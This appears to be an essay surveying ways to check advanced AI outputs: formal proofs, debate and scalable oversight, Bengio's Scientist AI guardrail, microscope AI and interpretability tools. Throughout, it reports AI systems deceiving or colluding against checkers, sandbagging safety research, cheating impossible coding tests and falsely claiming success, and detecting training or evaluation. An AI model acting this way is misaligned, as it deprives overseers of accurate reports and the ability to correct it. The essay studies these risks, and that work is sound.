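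The formal proof still limits how far an explanation can mislead readers, because they know the theorem is true whatever the explanation says. They can also formalise any further claim they want to rely on. When an intermediary such as Badea explains the construction in different words, this removes whatever the original wording might have conveyed, but the ideas still come from the system.

Some formal proofs follow arguments that people have already explained. Anthropic (2026) describes how Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean. The proof follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s, which mathematicians had studied for three decades. The formal version adds certainty, and anyone who wants to understand the theorem can read Wiles and Taylor's papers instead.

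### Proofs about the outside world

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proof to AI that acts in the world. They observed that even a superintelligence cannot prove something false if the logic and the checker are sound. AI systems would write software with proofs attached, much as Necula had suggested, and tamper-resistant hardware would run only software with a valid proof. A neural network's abilities lie in billions of numbers that are hard to verify, so other AI systems would first translate what the network had learnt into ordinary code.

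David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or provides a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

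The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the model. A little arithmetic makes this clearer. Suppose the verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most δ in the model, and that the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most ε. Then

P(harm) ≤ δ + ε

If δ is one in a billion but ε is one in a hundred, the guarantee is about one in a hundred. A better proof can reduce δ, but only observing the world can justify a smaller ε. ε must also cover situations the AI system itself brings about. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan the model allows may well find one that scores highly because the model is wrong.

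Andrew Dickson similarly argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, while the threats people most fear involve living bodies and whole societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. To prove a molecule harmless, the drug company would need a model of every process in the body that the molecule might affect.

Supporters of the approach reply that an incomplete model can still be cautious. It can include a range of possibilities, and the proof must then hold for all of them. But a system that may act only when every possibility is safe will often have to do nothing, which makes it less useful. Supporters also suggest monitoring the world while the system runs, and switching to a simple fallback if events depart from the model. That would work for a laboratory robot, which can stop, but it would not help a patient who has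 already swallowed a drug.

Developers can also prove limits on what a machine does, rather than proving what effects it will have. The drug company could build a synthesiser that makes only molecules on an approved list. The proof would need a model of the synthesiser but not of the human body. People would still have to decide what belongs on the list, just as an operator has to write the permitted answers for a low-bandwidth oracle.

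Since 2024, progress has been much faster on proofs than on world models. Besides the work on the 123 libraries, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the written standard. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering everything that a Linux process does while it runs one program on an ordinary x86 processor. The proof concerns the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The effort needed to produce such proofs would have been a large obstacle to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan in 2023, but it no longer is.

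Cryptographers are also working on proofs of where an answer came from. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a method for proving that a particular model produced a response. Such a proof could help inspectors confirm that a company is using the model it declared, and perhaps that the company is keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, but the proof is not evidence that the response is true or harmless.

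The software proofs do contain world models, though very small ones. As Keles points out, people still have to validate the models of the processor and Linux. But engineers design a processor to follow a written standard, and they can compare the model with that standard and with the chip. No such standard exists for the human body. The drug company could get a proof that its robot's software never orders a temperature above 80 degrees, but to find out whether a new molecule is toxic, it would have to make the molecule and test it.

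## Outputs that people or experiments must check

No proof can establish that a new molecule will cure a disease or that a tax reform will reduce poverty. People have to judge such outputs or try them out. But a capable system may be able to fool the people judging them, and a trial changes the world before anyone knows whether the idea is good.

### Which questions to ask

Operators can make checking easier by choosing their questions carefully. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred questions whose answers are specific, reversible and independently checkable. They contrasted a better bulldozer with a new world economy. Engineers can build one bulldozer from an oracle's plans, test it against the old model and scrap it if it is worse. A new world economy would affect everybody at once, would be hard to reverse and could not be run alongside the old one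 for comparison.

The drug company could apply the same rules. If it asks which of twenty compounds binds most tightly to a protein, the answer is specific, and a laboratory can test it within days. If it asks how to reorganise its research, the results may take years to appear and will have many other causes. The company can reverse a test-tube experiment by throwing the tube away, but it can't take back a drug that patients have swallowed. The check also has to be independent of the oracle. If a chemist asks the oracle what the toxicity results mean, the company is trusting the oracle again, even though its own staff ran the tests.

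These rules exclude many of the questions people would most like a superintelligence to answer. A company can accept this limit, since a better bulldozer is still worth having. But some researchers think that the first people to build a superintelligence will need it to provide a way to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

### Can people check a plan they could not have made?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called such a step a pivotal act. He argued that no AI output is both powerful enough to achieve one and simple enough for people to check first. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

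1. People cannot already perform a pivotal act, or they would not need the AI's help.
2. The AI's plan must therefore rely on something about the world that people do not know.
3. Without that knowledge, people cannot work out everything the plan would do.
4. A system that understands its situation can also choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.
5. So people cannot establish by inspecting the plan that it is safe.

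Yudkowsky compared checking an advanced AI's plans to someone from the thirteenth century studying the design of an air conditioner. That person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they have never heard of. He added that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in that field, because people could not be sure of fully understanding the plans of even a human rival who was equally clever and trying to fool them.

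Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that "verification is much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of practical research and development. For example, most people who can tell that a computer chip is fast could not have designed it.

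Christiano also rejected the idea that safety depends on one decisive act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or convincingly demonstrating that other systems are dangerous. People could check these one at a time. He expected AI to surpass people at research at about the same time as at persuasion, or perhaps earlier, because developers would mainly train it to do research. If research came first, people could benefit from its work before it could easily talk them into accepting bad work.

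The two men disagree less about human weakness than this suggests. Christiano accepted that people who score an AI's answers will make mistakes, and that the AI will eventually learn to reproduce them. He also accepted that some harmful actions may have no recognisable consequences for many years. An AI might tamper with measurements in ways that people would miss however long they examined its proposals.

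Their main claims are also compatible. If people would need ten thousand years to devise a plan and a hundred years to check it, checking is a hundred times easier, but nobody can do it in time. However, Yudkowsky's third step sets a very high standard. People never know everything that a human engineer's plan will do either, and they usually manage by testing it in stages and correcting what goes wrong, which works only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

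### A bridge, a drug and an economic policy

Christiano's argument applies well to a bridge design. Engineers who could not have produced the design can still calculate whether it will carry the expected traffic, add a margin for error, and park loaded lorries on the bridge before it opens. The designer's motives hardly matter to these checks, because how much the steel bends under a load doesn't depend on who designed the bridge.

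Even so, engineers can check only for dangers they have thought of. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind far weaker than those its designers had allowed for. They had considered how hard the wind would push the bridge, but not that it could make the deck twist. Engineers have since tested models of long bridges in wind tunnels. They could learn from the collapse because it destroyed only one bridge. An AI system with its own aims might deliberately look for gaps in engineers' knowledge, which nobody had done with the bridge.

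Inspection is much less useful for a drug. An expert who reads a chemical formula can rule out some bad molecules but can't tell whether a promising one will work. A clinical trial can show whether it works, even if nobody understands why. This is a good answer to the air conditioner example, since a person from the thirteenth century could notice the room getting cooler without knowing any physics.

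But that person would not think to measure the effect on the upper atmosphere. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed safe because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists realised only in the 1970s that these gases destroy the ozone layer. Experiments can show whether a thing does its job even if nobody understands how it works, but they are less helpful for finding harms that nobody has thought to look for.

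An economic policy is the hardest of the three to check. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that economists often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit their theories to existing data. A government can try a new benefit in a few towns, but that will not show how the benefit would affect prices and wages nationwide. People also change their behaviour in response to a policy, and political parties disagree about what would count as success. If an AI system proposed a complicated reform that relied on previously unnoticed economic effects, voters would mostly have to trust that the system was right.

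In *my ai model delta compared to christiano* (2024), AI safety researcher John Wentworth wrote that if he investigated almost any object in his house, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be in some way he had missed when he bought it. A buyer can easily check that a chair looks sturdy but may not connect it with a sore neck months later, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem. Wentworth expected AI research to have the same kind of hidden flaw if people delegated it without knowing what to look for.

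Readers of Wentworth's post reasonably objected that checking a chair is still easier than making one, and that people are much better off buying imperfect chairs than building their own. Wentworth answered that if survival depends on even one property of an AI system that people cannot check, being able to check all the others is not enough. Another reader gave examples, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, of ideas whose faults emerged only after large investments.

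### When the check is an action

In many experiments, people must carry out part of what the AI system proposed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that a general-purpose model could design new proteins. One task called for small proteins that would attach to five chosen targets, as many drugs must. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to test.

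*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported 19%. OpenAI's model did better when it revised existing proteins. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 bound their targets, and 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments kept their ability to bind.

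Nearly nine in ten of the new designs failed, although software had already selected the most promising. Nobody could have identified the 35 successes without making all 322. Making them carried little risk, since a protein in a tube is easy to destroy, but it was still a physical action that people took on a model's advice. If a design could do harm as soon as it existed, for example by spreading, testing it would cause that harm. Scientists therefore need another way to judge whether each test is safe before they run it, with less information than the test would give them.

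Binding is also only the first of many requirements for a drug. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine found with the help of generative AI, is much further along. It is being tested for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. In September 2026, the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before regulators decide on approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

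The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and follow each for 52 weeks, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) on the financial site 金融界. Patients receive either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Researchers will mainly compare how quickly the two groups lose forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath in.

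This is a strong test of whether rentosertib slows the disease, and it does not depend on trusting the AI that helped to find it. It is a much weaker test for rare or delayed harm. If half the patients, or 160 people, receive the drug and it kills one person in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one death from it is 1 − 0.999^160, or about 15%. The trial also cannot reveal an injury that takes five years to develop. To harm patients, a hostile system would have to find a molecule that slowed the disease for a year and did its damage later or rarely. That would be far harder than choosing any poison, so the trial would still provide considerable protection.

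### The temptation to skip the check

People with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis typically live only three to five years after diagnosis. If rentosertib works, some patients it could have helped will die before the trial ends and regulators reach a decision. The company must wait by law, but deaths like these explain why people look for ways around slow checks.

A short calculation shows when skipping a check looks attractive. Let *p* be the probability that a design is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *D* the benefit people lose by waiting if the design is good. Assume that the check would catch every harmful design. Waiting is then worthwhile on average if

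*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

which is the same as

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If a bad design would do nine times as much harm as the delay, waiting makes sense only while *p*, the chance that the design is bad, is above 10%. Each good result gives people a reason to lower their estimate of *p*, so the operators of a reliable system gradually stop checking it. This may be reasonable for an ordinary machine, but a long record of good answers is weaker evidence when a system has its own aims, because it could be earning trust for the one answer that matters to it.

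Faster AI increases the pressure on these checks. A model that proposes a thousand molecules a week will soon outpace any laboratory's testing, and waiting for results will then take up nearly all of the time, as Amdahl's law describes. A company that skips tests can overtake one that does them, so competition can weaken the checks on outputs as well as widen the range of outputs that operators allow. Drug regulators prevent much of this, but no regulator makes a firm test an AI's business strategy before adopting it.

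Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome people care about. For example, a trial might measure lung capacity, though patients want to live longer and breathe more easily. Such substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. An AI system that searched for drugs that improve the substitute measure might find more like these, even without any wish to do harm.

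### How well people notice wrong answers

When experiments are too slow or too expensive, a person has to read the answer and decide whether to believe it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how well people do this when the answer is wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also see advice from an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

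People in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In three later experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI advice and only 9.2% with it. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without.

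Paying participants ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten for a wrong one helped a little. They asked for advice less often, and those with access to the AI got 14% to 17% right, but people without it still got 27% to 33% right. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so their figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. It is usually sensible to follow a source that is usually right. Film trivia also gives readers very little to check, because they can't work out a detail like the colour of a turtle by reasoning. A chemist reviewing a proposed molecule knows the subject and can look for inconsistencies, and a mistake would cost the chemist's employer far more than ten cents. But the experiments do cast doubt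 on the common safeguard of letting people overrule the AI when they are unsure, because few participants felt unsure once they had seen an answer.

Experts also miss errors that nobody has hidden. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and Percy Heawood found the mistake only eleven years later. Proof checkers can now catch such mistakes in mathematics, but no equivalent exists for most plans and research reports.

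### Judges with AI assistants

If people can't find the faults in an AI's work unaided, another AI might point them out. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope the judge can recognise a good objection without being able to think of it. They call these methods scalable oversight because the methods are meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their judges.

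In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about short stories. The AI debaters had the full text and could quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. A broader study that year by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, where everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

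Also in 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

In the story experiments, the judge did not have the document but could understand any passage a debater quoted. A judge who lacks the necessary concepts has a harder problem. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided the work into small parts and debated each one. Experts might be in the same position with research far beyond their own level. Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking AI work at the level of the best human experts, since people have some experience judging work at that level.

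How much people can conclude from reading an answer also depends on who produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same detail would prove very little. A manager's review may catch an honest programmer's mistakes but miss a bug that a dishonest one carefully hid.

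Yudkowsky doubted that AI checkers would solve the problem, because two sufficiently intelligent systems with different aims might cooperate against their operators. An AI that designed a dangerous machine could, for instance, promise the checker a share of the gains. Christiano replied that developers need not rely on the checker's loyalty, because they can keep training until they find a system that raises convincing objections to other systems' proposals. This seems reasonable for systems that developers can still correct, but such training rewards objections that people find convincing, so its success depends on how well people can tell good objections from bad ones.

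Training on people's judgements can also make the remaining errors harder to find, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose a model makes a hundred mistakes, of which 90 are obvious and ten are subtle, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or about 86 in all. If training then eliminates every mistake they caught, 13 or 14 remain, and nine of those are subtle. In a second review, equally skilled reviewers would catch fewer than 40% of the remaining mistakes, down from about 86% in the first.

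Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans to have AI systems do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Their argument does not assume that the systems mean harm. They point out that models already misreport their work under pressure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. This behavior was easy to catch because the researchers knew the tasks were impossible, but a doubtful interpretation of an experiment is much harder to catch.

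They also warn that even correct studies can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all ten about once in a thousand times. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, and the model would then pass every one, its overall chance of passing rises to about 5%, fifty times higher. A reviewer who checked each study separately would find nothing wrong. In most sciences, later results would expose the mistake, but if it leads a developer to release a dangerous system, there may be no chance to correct it.

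Some safety research is much easier to check. Carlsmith distinguishes work that improves a clear numerical score, work that people can test with experiments or mathematics, and work that they can judge only by thinking about it. Anthropic has had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception. The agents' methods improved scores on safety tests while preserving the models' other abilities, and the best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit based on long conversations. Anthropic could establish all of this by running the methods, without knowing how the agents came up with them. People still have to use their judgement to decide whether a model that passes such tests would also behave well when it could do serious damage.

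A reviewer also sees only the work a system hands over. Carlsmith warns that a system with its own aims might deliberately withhold good research it could do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. To notice this, people need to know how well the system could have done, which they are least likely to know for problems nobody has solved.

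## Predictors without goals, and reading a model instead of asking it

An AI system with no goals of its own would have no reason to hold back good research or hide a flaw in a plan. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is trying to build such a system, a predictor that can model agents without being one. Under another proposal, microscope AI, researchers would study the inside of a trained network to find out what it has learned, instead of asking it for advice.

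### Scientist AI

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, has two parts, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described in 2025. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories and giving more weight to those that explain the data better. If *T* is a theory, *D* the data and *x* the circumstances, the probability of an event *y* is

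P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*y* | *x*, *T*)

where the sum runs over all the theories. The weight of a theory, P(*T* | *D*), depends on how well it predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Simpler theories start with an advantage.

Suppose the drug company asks whether a compound will damage patients' livers. Under the leading theory, which has a weight of 80%, the chance is 1%. Under a rival theory, which has a weight of 20%, it is 30%. The answer is the weighted average, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. A system that relied only on its best theory would have reported 1%, and the company might have gone ahead.

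The theories also help to choose experiments. A cheap test on liver cells is worth running if the two theories predict different results. The 2025 paper argues that a system could design experiments in this way without reinforcement learning. The company would then get some of the benefit that Gwern expected only from agents, because the system would choose its data, though chemists would still have to run the experiments.

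Bengio's team expects Scientist AI not to develop goals because it would avoid the two kinds of training they blame for unintended goals in language models. The first is training to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own ends. The second is training that rewards models for answers that people like.

To avoid imitation, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Suppose a supplier claims in a brochure that a solvent is harmless. An ordinary language model learns to write sentences like that. Scientist AI's data would record only that the supplier made the claim on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the solvent is harmless. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would count as facts, and nearly everything else as somebody's claim.

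To avoid rewarding influence, training must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what its answers cause. Developers therefore cannot choose the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, which rules out one of the routes to self-fulfilling forecasts that Hudson listed. They can still add the outcomes to a later version's training data. But this rule would not bind customers, who could still favour the predictors with the best records.

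### A limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor

With perfect training, the predictor's answers would match the probabilities that the data justify. Real training stops short of that, so Bengio and colleagues tried to limit the chance that it produces something dangerous along the way. They group all possible predictors by their training error and prove that, under certain assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

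Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many false answers that fit together. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the predictor wrongly calls 20 separate actions safe, and a random predictor has a one in ten chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of it making all 20 is one in 10^20. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for coordinating its mistakes.

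However, the mistakes may not be independent. A neural network uses many of the same internal settings for all its answers, so one misconception about a family of chemicals, or one hidden aim, could produce all 20 errors. *R* could then be far larger than the multiplication gives. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous patterns would still be rare among predictors with the same training error, but they support this with reasoning rather than measurements of *R* or *C* in a trained network.

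The most serious objection to the system itself is that training might produce goals even though nobody rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues accept that a goal-seeking process could form inside the network without appearing in the system's written explanations. They reply that such a process would have to distort many predictions to do serious harm, which would raise the training error. That is a fair answer if the goal requires constant lying, but a weaker one if a single lie at the right moment would be enough. The proof doesn't cover harms that a single mistaken answer could cause.

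### A check on agents

Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of some specified harm if the action goes ahead, *p*₁, and if it doesn't, *p*₀. In the 2026 version of the design, a guardrail blocks the action if

ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] > *α*

The left side measures how many times the action multiplies the odds of harm, and people choose the limit *α*. Suppose they allow a tenfold increase, which makes *α* about 2.3. If the drug company's agent proposes mixing two chemicals that would raise the chance of an explosion from 0.1% to 2%, the odds rise about twentyfold and the guardrail blocks the action. But an action that raised the chance from 30% to 50% would pass, because the odds would only slightly more than double. Operators would probably want a limit on the total risk as well.

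Yudkowsky worries that two AI systems might cooperate against their operators. A checker without goals would avoid this problem, because an agent would have nothing to offer it. But the checker would still need to predict the consequences of the agent's actions about as well as the agent does. Like Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code, it would also have trouble catching an agent that did harm through many small choices, none of which looked dangerous.

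In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

So far LawZero has mainly produced theory. In July 2026 it published the safety argument described above, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) said that the chance of training a dangerous system was extremely small under clearly stated conditions. It also mentioned experiments that could test those conditions. But LawZero's research list in November contained no results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues have described what the software that separates facts from claims must do,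 but they have not presented a finished method for doing it. They also don't want to start from an existing language model, so LawZero cannot simply convert one of today's systems.

In LawZero experiments on other developers' models, Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters during one sentence of a text. They then asked the models which sentence was affected, and the models often answered perfectly. After seeing a few examples, the models could also distinguish random noise from dropout, which developers often use during training to switch off parts of a network. A model that can recognise dropout might be able to detect when it is in training, and so when to behave well. These results support LawZero's concern about ordinary models but are not evidence that its alternative would work.

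### Rebuilding the agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. The program lists possible actions.
2. It asks the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the next question and repeats.

The predictor would still have no goal, because the user would have put the goal in the program. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee excludes both misuse and agents built on the predictor, and LawZero is working on ways to add agency. It would put the goal in separate code, which people can inspect, and have the guardrail check each action. This helps a careful user, because a goal written in a program is much easier to find than one buried in a network's billions of settings. A careless or malicious user with a copy of the predictor could leave out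 the guardrail.

The program also tends to choose actions that the predictor overrates, whatever the user's intentions. Suppose 1,000 possible actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by five percentage points. The highest estimate will be around 66%, and the program will choose that action even though it is no better than the others. The more actions the program considers, the more its choice depends on the predictor's errors. An exact Bayesian calculation would allow for this effect, but a neural network only approximates one.

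Even if nobody builds an agent, honest answers affect the world. A correct forecast can start a bank run, for example. The guardrail could withhold such a forecast before anyone reads it, but if the system normally answers questions about banks, its refusal to answer one may tell depositors enough to start the run anyway. If several forecasts would each come true if published, Bengio and colleagues have ordinary code choose between them by criteria that people can audit. This leaves the system with no incentive to favor a collapse, but the people who write the criteria then influence what happens to the bank. These problems come from the system's outputs, so they would remain even if training produced no hidden goals and every user meant well.

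A safe predictor would have to compete for customers with rival developers' agents, which can finish the job. LawZero responds to this by selling safety alongside the agents, which makes the guardrail a more practical first product than a predictor meant to replace them. But customers would still be using agents with wide outputs, and their safety would depend on how well the guardrail predicts harm.

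### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and pioneer of interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), proposed a way to use a model's knowledge without asking it for anything. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this idea, called microscope AI, in 2019 and 2020. Developers train a network to predict data and check that it isn't pursuing goals. Then they study what it has learnt and use that knowledge to make their own decisions.

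The drug company might train a network to predict toxicity from chemical structure. Used as an oracle, the network would predict which molecules were toxic. With microscope AI, the chemists would search inside the network for a pattern that activates on toxic molecules. They might discover that the pattern responds to an arrangement of atoms nobody had suspected, and could then avoid that arrangement in every drug they design.

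Microscope AI still follows the rule that a useful system must have an output, because information leaves the machine. The chemists usually have to run the network on some molecules to see how it responds, but they decide where to look, and the network doesn't compose a message for them. To deceive them, a system with its own aims would have to arrange its internal workings so that they would mislead anyone who studied them but still produce good predictions. That seems much harder than wording an answer carefully.

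Olah expected networks to become easier to read as their concepts approached the ones people use, and harder again as their concepts went beyond those. If that is right, microscope AI would work least well on the systems people could learn the most from.

### What four grandmasters learnt from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for knowledge that human experts lack, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays far better than any person and learnt entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach those concepts to people.

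The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, one that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from others it had considered. They kept a concept only if positions that illustrated it could improve the choices of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. To find new ideas, they also discarded concepts that matched human games too closely.

Four leading grandmasters each tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried a new set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set than on the first. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* concludes that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

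That result is encouraging for microscope AI, but the study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the concepts helped. Some of the improvement might have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had also selected concepts that a weaker player could learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is too strange to teach.

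Also, the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, which are the program's ordinary output, rather than the network itself. The researchers used the network's internal workings to choose the positions. This hardly matters in chess, because anyone who doubts a move can play the game out. But a chemist who learnt from a network's choice of molecules would have to trust the choice or test it in a laboratory.

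### How much of a model people can read

Language models are far larger than AlphaZero and have learnt about almost every subject. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain such models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that this had proved difficult and that the team now gave priority to safety work likely to produce benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

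Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to Cammarata, poor design was the main reason researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers had long believed, partly because of that layer, that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. With ordinary improvements, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons become easy to interpret.

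Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to know what the whole network has learned. If a large model had ten million neurons and a person needed one minute to read a description of each, reading them all would take about 80 years full-time. The reader would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Researchers will presumably give most of this reading to AI agents and read the agents' summaries, so they will again have to decide whether to trust an AI system's report.

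### Turning internal activity into text

A quicker method has a language model describe its own internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that works in three steps:

1. Researchers record the model's activity at some point in a text, as a long list of numbers.
2. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a short description in ordinary language.
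3. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.

Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction comes close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers used other methods to confirm such findings. The tool also helped AI agents work out what was wrong with a model deliberately given bad aims.

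According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases monitors for its deployed models on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

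A model writes the descriptions, and people have to decide whether to believe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. It rewards only what helps the second copy rebuild the numbers, and a description's wording can help with that as well as its meaning. The two copies start out identical, like the models that passed on a preference for owls through lists of numbers, so they might develop a shared code that readers would miss. The researchers' independent checks are some evidence against this, at least for the cases they examined.

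A monitor needs much less from these descriptions than microscope AI would. People checking whether a model represents its situation as a test need only a yes or no, and they can often verify the answer by changing the test. To learn new chemistry, they would need long, detailed descriptions of things they don't already know, and they would be reading advice again. If the tool reported that a network had linked some arrangement of atoms to liver damage, the drug company would have to make molecules with and without that arrangement and test them, just as it would if the same claim came from an oracle.
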